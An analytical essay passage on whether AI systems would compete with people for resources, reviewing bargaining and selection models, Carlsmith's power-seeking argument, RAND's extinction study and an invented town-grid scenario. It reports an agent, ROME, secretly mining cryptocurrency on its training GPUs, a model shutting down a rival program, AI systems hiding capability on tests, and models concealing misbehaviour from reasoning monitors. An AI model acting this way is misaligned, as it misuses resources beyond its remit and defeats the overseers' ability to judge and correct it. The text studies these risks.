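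The prompt pushed the model toward shutting down the other program. It described this as a common way to compete for resources, and the user had ruled out using less data. Nobody outside the test depended on the other program. Huang and colleagues ran 20 versions of this scenario but give no failure rate for it, so the example shows only that a 2026 model can shut down a rival program.

*Let It Flow* (2025), a paper from a research team affiliated with the Chinese technology company Alibaba, describes training ROME, an agent that writes and runs code, by rewarding it for completing tasks. During training, ROME used some of the graphics processors assigned to it to mine cryptocurrency, which means earning digital money by performing calculations. Nobody had asked it to, and its tasks didn't require it. The mining took computing power away from the training and raised the team's costs.

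The team found out when Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of security violations from the training servers. The researchers first suspected a wrong setting or an intruder. But the violations kept returning at irregular times, and the researchers matched them to periods in their training records when ROME was running code. The logs showed that ROME had started the actions that caused the violations. The team then created training examples of safe behaviour and, according to Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto*, tightened the restrictions on the model.

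The researchers call the mining an "instrumental side effect" of using rewards to train an agent to use tools. This explanation is weak because they don't show how mining could have earned ROME more reward. ROME may instead have been trying commands it had learned from text about computers. The researchers also don't report how many processors ROME used, for how long, or who would have received the money. Axios reported in March 2026 that neither the team nor Alibaba had immediately responded to its questions.

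The ROME incident is stronger evidence than the simulations that an agent can divert a real resource without a prompt suggesting it. It is weak evidence about how agents respond to scarcity, because nothing in the account suggests that ROME was short of anything. ROME misused processors that people had already given it, and the company bore the known cost. The main loss was electricity if those processors would otherwise have been idle, but the same behaviour could have delayed patients' treatment if a hospital had needed them to analyse scans.

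## Whether AI's dependence on people protects them

Butler expected machines to treat people kindly as long as they needed people to feed and repair them. AI systems still need people for nearly everything physical. This gives people leverage, because they can withhold something an AI system needs, or penalize it, if it treats them badly. Two mathematical models from November 2026 address how far this leverage protects people's share of resources, and what happens once that leverage is gone.

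### What AI still needs from people

| Need | What people do now | What would end the need |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Mine and refine materials, run the factories, own the finished computers | Robots that can run the whole supply chain |
| Power | Build and operate power stations, supply fuel, balance the grid | Power stations that machines can build, fuel and maintain |
| Repair | Replace failed parts, restart systems after a fault | Robots that can repair data centres and each other |
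| Law | Enforce contracts, recognise owners, approve grid connections | Legal rights for AI systems, or enough force to hold resources without them |

Automating most of this work wouldn't make AI independent of people. If robots could make 99 of the 100 parts in a chip-making machine, they still couldn't make the machine. Mohseni names two developments that would end the dependence: AI that can do all the work people do, and robots that can run the whole supply chain for computing without people. RAND researchers also consider that an AI would have to be able to survive without human maintainers before it could cause human extinction. If new tasks for people keep appearing, the dependence might never end.

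How much a system needs people also depends on how far ahead it plans. Suppose a tenth of a data centre's working machines fail each year and nobody replaces them. After one year 90% still work, but after ten years only 35% do. A system that can achieve its goal by next month could lose every technician with little effect on that goal. So Thompson's argument that an AI would leave people enough to go on producing applies only to a system with long-term goals.

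### How fast machines could build machines

The world has about 5 million industrial robots. If none wore out, and yearly installations grew from 600,000 in 2025 in proportion to the total, the number of robots would double in five to six years. But people still design, build and install these robots, so this estimate is weak evidence of how fast robots could multiply by themselves.

Robots that built robots could in theory multiply much faster. Suppose 1,000 robots could build another 1,000 in a year, along with the factories and power supply for them. If every new robot joined in, there would be 5 million after a little over 12 years. If each doubling took six months, it would take a little over six years. But if each robot needed one component that only people could make, and the factory they ran produced 600,000 a year, the total could grow by at most 600,000 a year, however quickly the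 robots assembled everything else.

Energy would limit the machines' growth even if they didn't need people. Korinek and Stiglitz estimate that people use about 0.1% of the sunlight reaching Earth, which leaves room for only ten doublings, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Machines that began with as much energy as humanity uses now, and doubled their use every year, would need half of the planet's sunlight after nine years and all of it after ten. They would compete with farms for sunlight well before then. The first few doublings would probably be slow, because turbines, transformers and grid connections already take years to get.

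Automating the last essential task that only people can do could matter more than all the automation before it, so people might appear to have plenty of leverage until shortly before they lose it.

### When an AI gains by paying people

In Mohseni's model, people get a share *x* of one unit of resources, which stands for things like land, energy and materials, and the AI gets the rest. The AI is fully productive only if people's share is large enough to sustain their labour, institutions and infrastructure. Otherwise, its output per unit of resources falls to a fraction of the full amount. That fraction is the AI's independence, which runs from 0 (it can produce nothing without people) to 1 (people add nothing to its output).

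The benefit people get from their share *x* of resources is 1 − e^(−*sx*), where *s* is how productive resources are in human hands. Before AI, people had all the resources and *s* was 1, so the benefit was 1 − e^(−1), or about 0.63. If AI makes resources four times as productive for people, a quarter of the resources gives them the same benefit as before, because 4 × ¼ is 1.

Suppose that sustaining human labour takes a share of 0.3, slightly more than that quarter. An AI that cares only about its own goal can pay people 0.3 and use the remaining 0.7 at full productivity, or keep everything and produce less from it:

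| Independence | Output if it pays people 0.3 | Output alone | Better for the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 | Pay |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | Either |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.8 | Go alone |

Exchange can leave both people and AI systems better off only while the AI's independence is below 1 minus the share that sustains human labour or the share that leaves people as well off as before AI, whichever is larger. Here the larger share is 0.3, so the limit is 0.7. Comparative advantage doesn't remove this limit, because it implies only that people add something, and they have to add more than they need to receive.

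The AI's capability doesn't appear in the condition. An AI that becomes ten times as capable produces ten times as much both with people and without them, so the comparison doesn't change. Greater capability would end the exchange only if it made the AI more independent, as Mohseni assumes it will.

If several AI systems wanted to work with the same people and only one could, they would bid up the human share of the resources. But no system would offer more than half at an independence of 0.5, or more than a tenth at 0.9.

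The sharp cut-off at 0.3 is a simplification. In the model, people who receive 0.29 contribute nothing, but a real workforce on short rations would probably still do some work. An AI might then provide only enough resources to keep the most useful tenth of human labour.

### A fallback can be worse than life before AI

Even if a deal could leave both people and AI systems better off, they may not make that deal. Bargaining guarantees people only what they would have if bargaining failed. This can be worse than life before AI, because a failed bargain doesn't take people back to a world without AI. They might lose a war, or lose land and energy to AI systems that can outbid them.

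Suppose people had a benefit of 0.63 before AI and would lose 60% of it if bargaining failed, leaving them with 0.25. Suppose also that sustaining human labour takes only 0.1 of the resources. An AI with nearly all the bargaining power would offer people that 0.1, which gives them a benefit of 0.33. Both sides prefer this peaceful agreement to no agreement, but it leaves people with about half the benefit they had before AI.

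If their labour had needed a share of 0.3, the same AI would have had to give them that share, and people would have had a benefit of 0.70. In this model, people whose labour takes a lot of resources to sustain are safer than people who can work on very little, as long as the AI still needs their labour.

Mohseni also ran the model with 16,384 combinations of parameters. A share that benefited both sides existed in 62.3% of them, but when the AI didn't care about people at all, the two sides agreed on such a share in only 36.8%. The difference is due to the AI's bargaining power. These figures depend on the ranges chosen for the parameters and are not probabilities.

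### The power to do damage

People also have leverage if they can do damage, for example by cutting off power or destroying equipment. At an independence of 0.8, the AI in the example does better alone. But if it would lose 0.15 of its potential output when a bargain failed, it would have only 0.65 by acting alone, and giving people 0.3 would be worthwhile again. Even a fully independent AI might leave people the quarter they need if they could otherwise destroy more than a quarter of its output.

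This is deterrence rather than mutual benefit, because the AI would still prefer a world without people. The deterrence also weakens as the AI grows. If the AI's potential output rises tenfold while the damage people can do stays the same in absolute terms, the loss shrinks from 0.15 to 0.015. Going alone then gives the AI 0.785, so the threat of damage no longer deters it.

People who see their leverage shrinking have a reason to act early. Mohseni models this as a choice between halting AI development and allowing a more powerful, more independent AI to renegotiate later. Both sides might gain from continuing if the AI could guarantee people a good share afterwards. But people have little reason to trust a promise that the AI will soon be strong enough to break, so they may halt development, and both sides would lose those gains. Any mechanism that binds the AI to later terms would have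 to be in place while people can still stop it.

People would also need to know when to halt an AI. If they halt every AI they find to be highly capable, a capable system has a reason to do badly on tests, even if it cares about people. In the model, when highly capable systems lose little by hiding their ability and are unlikely to be caught, they all hide it, so people can't use poor test results to tell which ones are safe. Mohseni therefore advises against halting a system because of its capability alone.

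### How much an independent AI would have to care

Once an AI doesn't depend on people at all and they can't hurt it, people keep a share of the resources only if the AI gives some weight to their welfare. In the model, this weight is the AI's alignment, which ranges from 0%, where the AI counts only its own goal, to 100%, where it counts only the benefit to people.

If an AI has all the bargaining power, people are as well off as they were before AI when the weight reaches *k*/(*k* + *s*/e), where *k* is the AI's capability (its output towards its own goal per unit of resources) and e is about 2.718. The table compares a world where human productivity stays at four times its old level with one where it rises as fast as the AI's capability.

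| AI capability | Weight needed if human productivity stays at 4 | Weight needed if human productivity keeps pace |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 10 | 87% | 40% |
| 100 | 98.5% | 40% |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 40% |

The exact percentages mean little because they depend on the units used to measure each side's benefits. The trend shows how much the result depends on the premise that the AI's goals are insatiable. If the value of each unit of resources to the AI keeps growing relative to its value to people, a small imperfection in the AI's alignment is enough for people to lose their share. Moderate care for people is enough to protect them if the resources required to meet their needs shrink just as fast.

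Mohseni reran the combinations with goals that gain no value as capability rises. None then needed a weight of 90% or more, compared with 42% under insatiable goals. Exchange worked without any care in 36.8% of combinations both times. The assumption of insatiable goals therefore affects how well aligned an independent AI must be, but not the finding that exchange stops working as independence rises.

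That finding does depend on the assumption that the total supply of resources is fixed, so whatever people keep is lost to the AI. This means that two of the five conditions, overlapping need and slow supply, are met from the start. An AI that could get energy more easily from a source people don't use would have less reason to take theirs.

### Repair as a reward for helping

Lo and Zhao ask which AI systems would multiply, rather than what a single AI would agree to. Their model consists of lineages, each made up of many running copies with the same trained behaviour. In every cycle of training and deployment, a copy either spends all its resources on producing more copies or gives up some of those resources to do something useful for people. A behaviour becomes common if it leads to more copies, whether or not the copies understand this.

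Copies that share software, hardware or power can also fail together. To show how many copies can run at once, Lo and Zhao cite OpenAI's report that it ran roughly 10,000 agents simultaneously on a famous mathematics problem in September 2026. After a shared failure, a lineage recovers only if somebody restores its copies. If people restore the copies that helped them and leave the others switched off, helping people improves a lineage's chance of recovering.

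Suppose a failure occurs in 5% of cycles, and a copy that helps people produces 10% fewer new copies. In a normal cycle a self-serving copy becomes 2 and a helpful one becomes 1.8. After a failure, people restore every helpful copy and nothing else. Over 100 cycles with five failures:

- A lineage that never helps dies out at the first failure.
- A lineage that always helps survives every failure but grows more slowly in the other 95 cycles.
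- A lineage in which half of the copies help loses half of its copies at each failure, but still ends up about five times as large as the one that always helps.

Selection therefore favours a mixture of copies that help and copies that don't. If help is perfectly accurate and copies don't repair themselves, the best share of helpful copies is the chance of a failure divided by the loss from helping, or 5%/10% = 50%.

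How accurately people tell helpful copies from self-serving ones matters as much as how often they restore copies. If people restore both kinds equally often, selection never favours helping, because both get the same protection but only the helpful copies give anything up for it. In the example, selection favours helping only if people restore helpful copies more than 74% of the time and self-serving ones less than 26% of the time.

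People can also reward helpful systems in normal times, for instance with money or computing power. If the extra reward makes up for the resources they use to help, selection favours copies that always help, however rare failures are. This may be the more relevant case today, because companies withdraw unpopular models and expand the ones that customers pay for.

### Self-repair, crowding and free riding

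An AI lineage that can restore its own copies gains less from human help. The table continues the example, with self-repair measured relative to what people can restore.

| Accuracy of human help | Self-repair | Share of helpful copies that selection favours |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | None | 50% |
| 90% | None | 38% |
| 100% | 30% of human capacity | 21.5% |
| 90% | 30% of human capacity | 2.5% |
| 100% | 60% of human capacity | 0% |

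AI systems stop helping people before they become as good at repair as people are. In this example, with perfect accuracy, they stop when their repair capacity passes 53% of human capacity.

The change can also be abrupt. Suppose a lineage can spend resources either on helping people or on its own repair equipment, and each unit spent on helping brings it nine units of restoration. Selection favours helping if a unit spent on equipment brings eight, but if better technology raises that to ten, selection favours spending only on equipment, and helping drops to zero.

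An AI population can outgrow human help without any new technology. Suppose people can do 1,000 units of repair after a failure, and each copy can do 0.1 units for itself. With 1,000 copies, people can offer one unit per copy, and selection favours helping in about 40% of copies. With 5,000 copies, people can offer 0.2 units per copy, and the share falls to 2.5%. With 6,000 copies, the share is zero. If the AI population can keep growing without people, helping eventually disappears permanently.

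People may also stop checking which systems were helpful, because checking takes effort and everyone enjoys the results. When the benefits are shared equally, people who don't check do better than those who do, however many people check. In the example, even if checkers never make mistakes, at least 49% of people must check before selection favours any helping, assuming the rest decide at random. If checkers keep enough of the benefit for themselves, checking can sustain itself, but only once enough people already do it.

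Lo and Zhao treat checking as a trait that spreads over human generations of 25 to 30 years. This is unconvincing as a forecast, because a government could set up a tax-funded inspectorate in a few years. But taxpayers and companies also have an incentive to leave the cost to others, and they could act on it much sooner than natural selection could take effect.

Mohseni finds a similar problem with monitoring. Suppose aligned systems leave people a quarter of the resources and misaligned ones leave nothing. If monitors catch half of the misaligned systems and take away 60% of their resources, the average penalty is 30%. That is more than the quarter that aligned systems give up, so the misaligned ones die out. If monitors catch only 40%, the average penalty falls to 24% and the misaligned systems spread. If the monitors are AI systems, some of them may be misaligned too. In the first case,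 misaligned systems then take over if they already make up more than a sixth of the total, because too few reliable monitors remain.

Heavier penalties don't necessarily help. In an example from Lo and Zhao, evaluators misjudge a tenth of systems, and selection favours real compliance only if the penalty removes between about 12% and 56% of a system's growth. Below that range, systems that ignore people grow faster despite the penalty. Above it, honest systems lose so much growth to mistaken penalties that systems which only look helpful grow faster. Lo and Zhao also cite an experiment in which researchers penalised models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models kept misbehaving but hid it.

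### When the human population declines

Selection can favour some help for people without favouring enough. Lo and Zhao give human population growth a simple equation:

growth = *g* + *E* × [*fb* − (1 − *f*)*h*]

Here *g* is human growth without AI, *f* is the share of helpful copies, *b* is the benefit from helpful ones and *h* is the harm from the others. *E* is people's exposure to AI, which rises as AI becomes more abundant relative to people. The human population eventually falls to zero if two conditions hold:

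1. AI could outgrow the human population even without human help.
2. The share of helpful copies that selection favours is below (*h* − *g*/*E*ₘₐₓ)/(*b* + *h*), where *E*ₘₐₓ is the highest level that exposure can reach.

If each helpful copy does twice as much good as each of the others does harm, and exposure has no upper limit, one third of copies must be helpful for people to survive. In the lineages that could do 30% of people's repair work for themselves, only 21.5% of copies were helpful, so people would not survive even though some copies still helped them.

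In the model, AI that can't repair itself at all can't drive people to extinction. As the human population falls, fewer people are left to restore AI after failures, so AI collapses and people recover. The model supports Butler to this extent, although people might go through repeated declines.

When AI systems can repair themselves, the outcome can depend on luck. A larger human population can restore more copies, which makes helping more worthwhile and lets the population grow further. A decline in population reinforces itself in the same way. In one set of 1,000 simulations with identical starting conditions, people came out ahead within ten generations in 52%. Of the two runs shown in detail, the one that went well for people had five AI failures in the first human generation, while the one that went badly had only one. The early failures slowed AI's growth and gave people time to increase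 their capacity to help.

The growth equation is the weakest part of the argument. It assumes that every copy that doesn't help people harms them, and that the harm increases with the number of copies, but it gives no mechanism. It treats a data centre that takes a town's water the same as one that runs on its own solar panels in a desert, if neither helps people. A falling population also doesn't necessarily mean worse lives, since people may have fewer children because they are better off. The result is also sensitive to *g* and *E*ₘₐₓ. If exposure has an upper limit and *g*/*E*ₘₐₓ is larger than *h*, people survive even when no AI helps them. Lo and Zhao acknowledge that they don't derive these effects from any model of production or resources. Their results about when selection favours helping don't use the equation, so its weaknesses don't affect them.

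They also tried 400,000 combinations of parameters with no self-repair and unlimited exposure. Selection favoured enough helping in only 2.4% of them. Adding a reward for helping in normal times, worth 20% of a copy's usual growth, raised this to 36.4%. They call the ranges illustrative, and nobody has good data on how often a failure would wipe out every copy that people didn't restore. The comparison is more useful than either number, because it suggests that regular rewards could do more to encourage good behaviour than the prospect of rescue after rare disasters.

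### Would property and contracts keep the peace?

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein propose giving AI systems a reason to keep trading with people. They argue that current law pushes people and capable AI systems towards conflict. An AI system is a company's property, so the company can delete it, take anything it earns and break any promise made to it. A system with goals of its own therefore has little to lose by resisting, and people who expect resistance have a reason to strike first.

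One model represents the conflict as a game between people and AI systems. If both sides leave each other alone, each gets 3,000 points. If both attack, each gets 1,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Attacking is better for each side whatever the other does, so both attack, and each gets 2,000 points less than it would have in peace.

A contract not to attack wouldn't help, because after a successful attack there might be no court left to enforce it. Salib and Goldstein instead suggest letting AI systems make ordinary contracts, own property and sue for damages. A system might design a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it likes. A court can enforce a deal of that size. If each deal is worth 3 points to each side, after 1,667 deals both have more than the 5,000 points they could have got from a surprise attack.

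The result depends on trade lasting that long. If each deal had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the last, the expected total would be about 3,000 points, and attacking would earn more. With a 1 in 10,000 chance, the expected total would be about 30,000. Each side must also expect the other to keep trading, since a side that trades while the other attacks still gets nothing. Contract rights make peace a stable outcome of the game, but mutual attack is still a stable outcome too.

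Rights would also make punishment more effective, because an AI system with savings and contracts could lose them. If a system already expects to be deleted, a court has no further penalty to threaten it with.

Salib and Goldstein limit the proposal to AI systems of roughly human ability. They exclude systems that could reliably overpower humanity, which might need nothing from people and risk nothing by attacking them. Mohseni objects that AI systems would move towards that position as they became more independent, because the gains from trade fall to zero as an AI stops needing people. Salib and Goldstein expect that people will have something worth buying for much longer than many others think.

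Peaceful trade also wouldn't guarantee people enough land or energy, because AI systems that could own property could lawfully outbid them for both. Korinek and Stiglitz therefore suggest limiting people's right to sell scarce resources to AI. Contract rights for AI could reduce the risk of war but increase the risk that people lose resources this way.

### Less need, but also less reason to harm

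Barnett, who also favours legal rights for AI, thinks the loss of human leverage is less frightening than it sounds. Barnett argues in the comments on *Consider granting AIs freedom*, a December 2024 post, that as people become less important to the economy, harming them may become easier for AI but also less useful. Hunter-gatherers rarely get in the way of anyone's plans today because they don't control governments or armies. If they did, people who disliked their policies would have a reason to oppose them.

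This is a good argument against expecting AI to deliberately attack people as rivals, but it is less relevant to competition for resources. Farmers and ranchers took much of the land where hunter-gatherers lived because they wanted it, whether or not the inhabitants threatened them. Barnett raises a similar objection, that people often kill wild animals incidentally when they clear forests, but doubts that AI would treat people this way. Barnett expects AI to create so much wealth that people could have a comfortable retirement even in fairly bad scenarios.

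A critic in the same discussion replies that AI systems with no concern for people could all gain by agreeing to take what people own. Any deal that avoided a fight would be extortion from the start, and its terms would get worse as the AI systems stood to lose less by fighting. Eventually they might offer people only a painless death in return for not resisting. The critic also argues that human societies are peaceful largely because most people want to follow shared norms, and that a population of AI systems might not.

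Mohseni accepts part of Barnett's argument. If an AI can get everything it wants without taking what people have, people lose nothing when bargaining fails, and they can be as well off as before AI even though it no longer needs them. They become worse off only if the AI also wants their resources.

Growth alone doesn't determine whether people keep the resources they need. If they needed only 0.1% of all resources, an AI that cared about them even moderately could easily spare that share, but one that didn't care at all would still take it if doing so was easy enough.

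### Institutions that served people because they needed them

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and co-authors argue that states, economies and cultures have served human interests partly because they relied on human labour and thinking. If AI takes over that work, these institutions could gradually stop serving people's needs, even if no AI system seeks power. As a precedent, Mohseni points out that states tend to be less accountable to their citizens when they depend little on citizens' taxes.

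An AI's dependence on people in general may not protect any particular group of them. If an AI needs electricity and any of ten towns can supply it, the towns will undercut one another until the winner gets no more than it would have had without a deal. This competition is a problem for models that treat humanity as a single bargaining party. A group has leverage if it controls something the AI can't get elsewhere, such as the only factory for a certain chip. Competing suppliers can also have leverage if they refuse to undercut each other.

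Mohseni considers a case in which 5% of people control the computing that an AI needs. They stay better off than before AI, even if the AI doesn't care about them, until its independence passes 0.92. For the other 95% to be better off than before AI, the AI must give their welfare a weight of 81% when its independence is only 0.5. The groups differ because Mohseni assumes that the majority has less bargaining power and more to lose in a conflict. If the groups were equal in both respects, the majority would need no care from the AI when its independence is 0.5. Laws that spread control of computing, or its income, more widely could therefore protect people while AI still depends on some of them.

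People may also give up their leverage because keeping it takes resources. Lo and Zhao consider people who can either rely on AI or give up some resources to keep the ability to manage without it. That ability is useful only when AI fails. If keeping it takes 30% of what people would otherwise have and AI fails badly in 6% of generations, selection favours 6%/30%, or 20%, of people keeping it. More reliable AI would lower this share. The people who can run a power station by hand are also the ones who could credibly threaten to switch off a data centre, so a society that kept only enough of them for emergencies might have too few to give it bargaining power.

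## How analysts test a scenario step by step

Models of bargaining and populations show what follows from a set of assumptions, but they can't establish whether a particular story about AI could happen in a particular place. To judge that, analysts break the story into separate claims and look for evidence on each.

A scenario in which software leaves a town without water depends on at least four claims: the software can stop the pumps, it would stop them in a drought, nobody would notice in time, and staff couldn't restart the pumps by hand. An engineer can check what the software can do by reading its permissions, and what it tends to do by running it on a simulated waterworks. A surprise drill would test the staff. If they restart the pumps within ten minutes, the scenario fails, however capable the software is.

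### Six premises with a probability for each

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) divided one argument that AI could cause a catastrophe into six premises. They concern systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power, such as scientific research or military strategy, make and carry out plans, and understand what they would gain from power over people. Carlsmith gave each premise a probability, assuming that all the earlier premises were true.

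| Premise, by 2070 | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems is possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive ones that will | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently powerless | 40% | 5.4% |
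| That outcome is an existential catastrophe, meaning it destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

These numbers date from April 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released. In May 2022, Carlsmith raised the total to more than 10%. Carlsmith (2025) still put the chance that AI destroys or disempowers humanity in double digits, in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*.

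The total varied widely, from about 1% to about 40%, when Carlsmith tried low and high values for the premises. The method is more useful for finding where people disagree. A group of superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting contests) later put the probability of the same catastrophe at 1%. They disagreed most with Carlsmith about whether a trillion dollars of damage would grow into permanent disempowerment, which they put at 5% and he put at 40%. Evidence about how well people recover from large AI failures would therefore help more to resolve this disagreement than evidence about how soon powerful AI will arrive.

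### How the numbers multiply

If a scenario has five steps, and each has a 50% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole scenario has about a 3% chance (0.5⁵). If each step has an 80% chance, the total is about 33%, or about ten times as high. Yet few people could say with confidence whether a step in an unfamiliar future has a 50% or an 80% chance.

Analysts can multiply the probabilities of the steps only if they estimate each one assuming that the earlier steps have happened. Suppose half of all summers are hot, and that each of five steps towards a blackout has a 90% chance in a hot summer and a 10% chance in a mild one. Each step then happens in half of all summers, and multiplying those averages gives 3%. But all five steps happen in 59% of hot summers and almost never in mild ones, so the real chance is about 30%. Once one step has happened, the summer is probably a hot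 one, which makes the remaining steps more likely.

A connection between steps can also lower the risk. If a small blackout in June leads the town to install an automatic cut-off, a large one in August becomes less likely. Carlsmith expects warnings of this kind before AI does a trillion dollars of damage, and cites them as one reason the fourth premise could be false.

Carlsmith's probabilities are conditional on the earlier premises, so multiplying them is valid. But people find it hard to imagine that the earlier premises have come true, so they may set the later probabilities too low.

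A long list of steps can make a risk look too small for another reason. People are often reluctant to give any step more than 90%. Ten steps at 90% multiply to 35%, and twenty to 12%, even if every step is in fact nearly certain. The superforecasters' answers may show this effect. They gave the last three premises 25%, 5% and 40%, which multiply to 0.5%. Even if they had been certain of the first three premises, the chain would give only half of the 1% they chose when asked about the whole scenario. (Averages across a group don't have to multiply neatly, so this isn't proof of a mistake.)

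Carlsmith tried to guard against the effect by shortening the argument to three premises, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%. These multiply to 4.6%, close to the original estimate. This is a weak check because Carlsmith was already used to thinking in terms of the original six premises. Using very few premises is also risky, since one broad claim can hide several things that all have to happen.

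A chain of premises also describes only one route. If three independent routes lead to the same disaster and each has a 10% chance of happening, the chance that at least one happens is 27%. Carlsmith therefore treats the 5% estimate as a lower bound and would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking that doesn't fit all six premises.

Some critics prefer to start by listing what has to go right. If safety requires five independent things and each has an 80% chance of happening, the chance that people are safe is only about 33%. Whether this is the better description depends on how the protections work. If a town needs all five of its barriers to prevent a blackout, a single failure puts it in danger, but if any one barrier is enough, the town is in danger only if all five fail.

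### A search for any route to extinction

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, which RAND published in May 2025, uses no probabilities. Michael Vermeer, who also led RAND's paper on hacked robots, worked on it with an engineer and a mathematician. They began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove it. Vermeer explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that they asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try.

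| Technology | Main obstacle | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | People are too numerous and dispersed for all 12,000 or so warheads to kill everyone | No plausible route to extinction |
| Engineered pathogens | Even 99.99% lethality would leave more than 800,000 people, and some communities would isolate themselves | The team couldn't rule it out |
| Deliberate heating of the planet | Someone would have to make a few hundred megatons of very powerful greenhouse gases without anyone stopping them | A true extinction threat, but the team couldn't say how AI would be instrumental |

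The team found that an AI would need four capabilities to cause extinction:

1. It would have to have extinction as an objective.
2. It would have to control the key physical systems, such as chemical plants or the means to launch weapons.
3. It would have to persuade people to help, and conceal what it was doing for long enough.
4. It would have to keep running without human maintainers, because it would still have to reach the last survivors after society had collapsed.

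An AI that lacked any of these four capabilities would fail. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the report's conclusion that extinction isn't plausible unless an actor intends it, and that even such an actor would face significant constraints. Vermeer does think someone could build an AI with all four capabilities, perhaps without meaning to. He opposes halting AI development because people want its benefits, and recommends measures that would guard against catastrophe whether or not AI is the cause, such as better pandemic surveillance and fewer nuclear weapons.

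The Existential Risk Observatory, an organisation that works on threats to humanity's survival, replied that an AI wouldn't have to kill everyone to take control. Its example is the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which killed about 1,150 people, or about 0.01% of the Dutch population of 9 million, after which the Netherlands surrendered. An AI that had gained control in this way could cause extinction later, by any method, however slow. The Observatory also objected that the team gave no reason why an advanced AI would use only three technologies.

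The second objection is logically sound. Three unconvincing scenarios can't prove the team's hypothesis, because a single convincing one would still disprove it. The Rotterdam example is good evidence that conquest takes far fewer deaths than extinction. But it gives little reason to think the conquest would last, since the occupation ended after five years, largely because other countries went on fighting. An AI would have to defeat or deter every group that could resist it, and nothing in the example suggests this would be easy.

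### Does taking resources require an aim to kill?

An AI could leave people without water or power without aiming to harm anyone. Software that uses all the electricity it can get to calculate digits of pi would be enough. How much the other three capabilities matter depends on how bad the outcome is.

| Capability | For a local shortage | For a permanent loss of what people need |
|---|---|---|
| Objective of extinction | Not needed | Not needed, if the AI has no regard for people |
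| Control of physical systems | Not needed if it can buy the resource | Needed, directly or through people who cooperate |
| Persuasion or concealment | Not needed if the owners approve | Needed while people could still stop it |
| Survival without maintainers | Not needed | Needed, unless people depend on the AI too much to stop maintaining it |

RAND's requirement is still reasonable for extinction itself. Draining a river to supply a data centre would not involve pursuing people who moved away, so somebody would probably survive. Competition could kill everyone unintentionally only if it used up something that nobody could get elsewhere, such as the sunlight that crops need. Carlsmith includes this possibility in a list of ways AI could disempower people, describing it as enough indifference to the food, water, air and energy they live on.

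### Pathways and barriers

In their October 2026 analysis, Sienicki and Sienicki follow a harmful process from its start, through its effects on the world and its spread, to the failure of attempts to stop it and recover from it. At each step they ask what could interrupt the process, and they don't count evidence for one step as evidence for the next. They don't multiply probabilities for a whole scenario or search for a single working route.

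Analysts also require anyone who predicts a permanent catastrophe to say which kind. Humanity could become extinct, permanently lose the ability to sustain a civilisation, or survive in comfort but permanently lose its influence over the future. Only the last could happen without a sudden disaster, for example if people handed one decision after another to AI systems until they could no longer take any of them back.

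Sienicki and Sienicki write the total risk as *p*(1 − *Q*) + *r*, where *p* is the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe, *Q* is the chance of avoiding all three permanent outcomes after it, and *r* is the chance of reaching one of them without such a catastrophe. If *p* is 10%, *Q* is 95% and *r* is 1%, the total risk is 1.5%. Two thirds of that comes from gradual change, which an analysis of disasters alone would miss.

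*Q* can fall even when safety improves. Suppose that in 1,000 possible futures there are 100 catastrophes, 10 of which are permanent, so *Q* is 90%. A new safeguard prevents 70 of the recoverable catastrophes and 5 of the permanent ones. Of the 25 catastrophes that remain, 5 are permanent, so *Q* falls to 80% even though the risk of a permanent catastrophe has halved.

The formula includes no estimates, so a government can't use it alone to judge how worried to be. The paper instead recommends measuring the probabilities of narrower events that people can test, such as staff detecting a specific fault while they can still do something about it. Suppose a waterworks runs 20 drills. Staff notice the fault in time in 18 of them, but fix it in only 9. The protection works 45% of the time, and better alarms would help little, because 9 of the 11 failures happen after staff notice the fault.

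### A hot, dry summer

Suppose the town with a 100-megawatt supply has a hot, dry summer. Air conditioning raises the homes' demand to 75 megawatts every afternoon. The computing site uses 40, including its cooling, and the waterworks uses 5, for a total of 120. A battery can supply the missing 20 megawatts for five hours, until the evening is cooler. Separate programs run the site's cooling, the battery, the water pumps and the site's energy purchases.

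One morning, the purchasing program forecasts high afternoon prices. It buys the battery's whole output for use before 3 pm so that the site can run extra jobs early, and the battery's program accepts because the offer is higher than the price it forecast. The town's water tank is low because the pump program has been waiting for cheaper power, and the cooling program is evaporating more water because of the heat. Every program has followed its instructions, but at 3 pm the battery is empty and the grid operator cuts every user's power by a sixth, which slows the pumps when the tank needs filling.

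This case is invented. RAND has also used a scenario in which AI controls water and power supplies, but assuming something in an exercise isn't evidence that it will happen. Analysts can use the five conditions for dangerous competition to check each part of the story.

1. *Overlapping need.* Meter readings would show whether the homes, the site and the waterworks all need the most on the same afternoons. For water, the overlap is realistic, since most recent data-centre construction in the United States has been in areas with high water stress. A separate supply, such as recycled water for cooling, could prevent the conflict. That barrier has failed if the site's use of drinking water jumps on hot days.

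2. *Slow supply.* The evidence is strong here too, as PJM's shortfall and the long waits for turbines and grid connections show. The town's barriers are its battery and imports from neighbouring grids. A battery that is nearly empty at 3 pm is a clear sign of failure, and so is a neighbour that cancels its exports because it has the same heatwave.

3. *Access.* Permissions and payment logs show what each program can reach. Government cyber security agencies report that companies mostly keep language models away from the controls of physical equipment, which makes direct seizure of the pumps unlikely. The purchasing program, however, needs only an account. The town could reserve part of the battery that no program can buy. If the log records a sale from that reserve, the barrier has failed.

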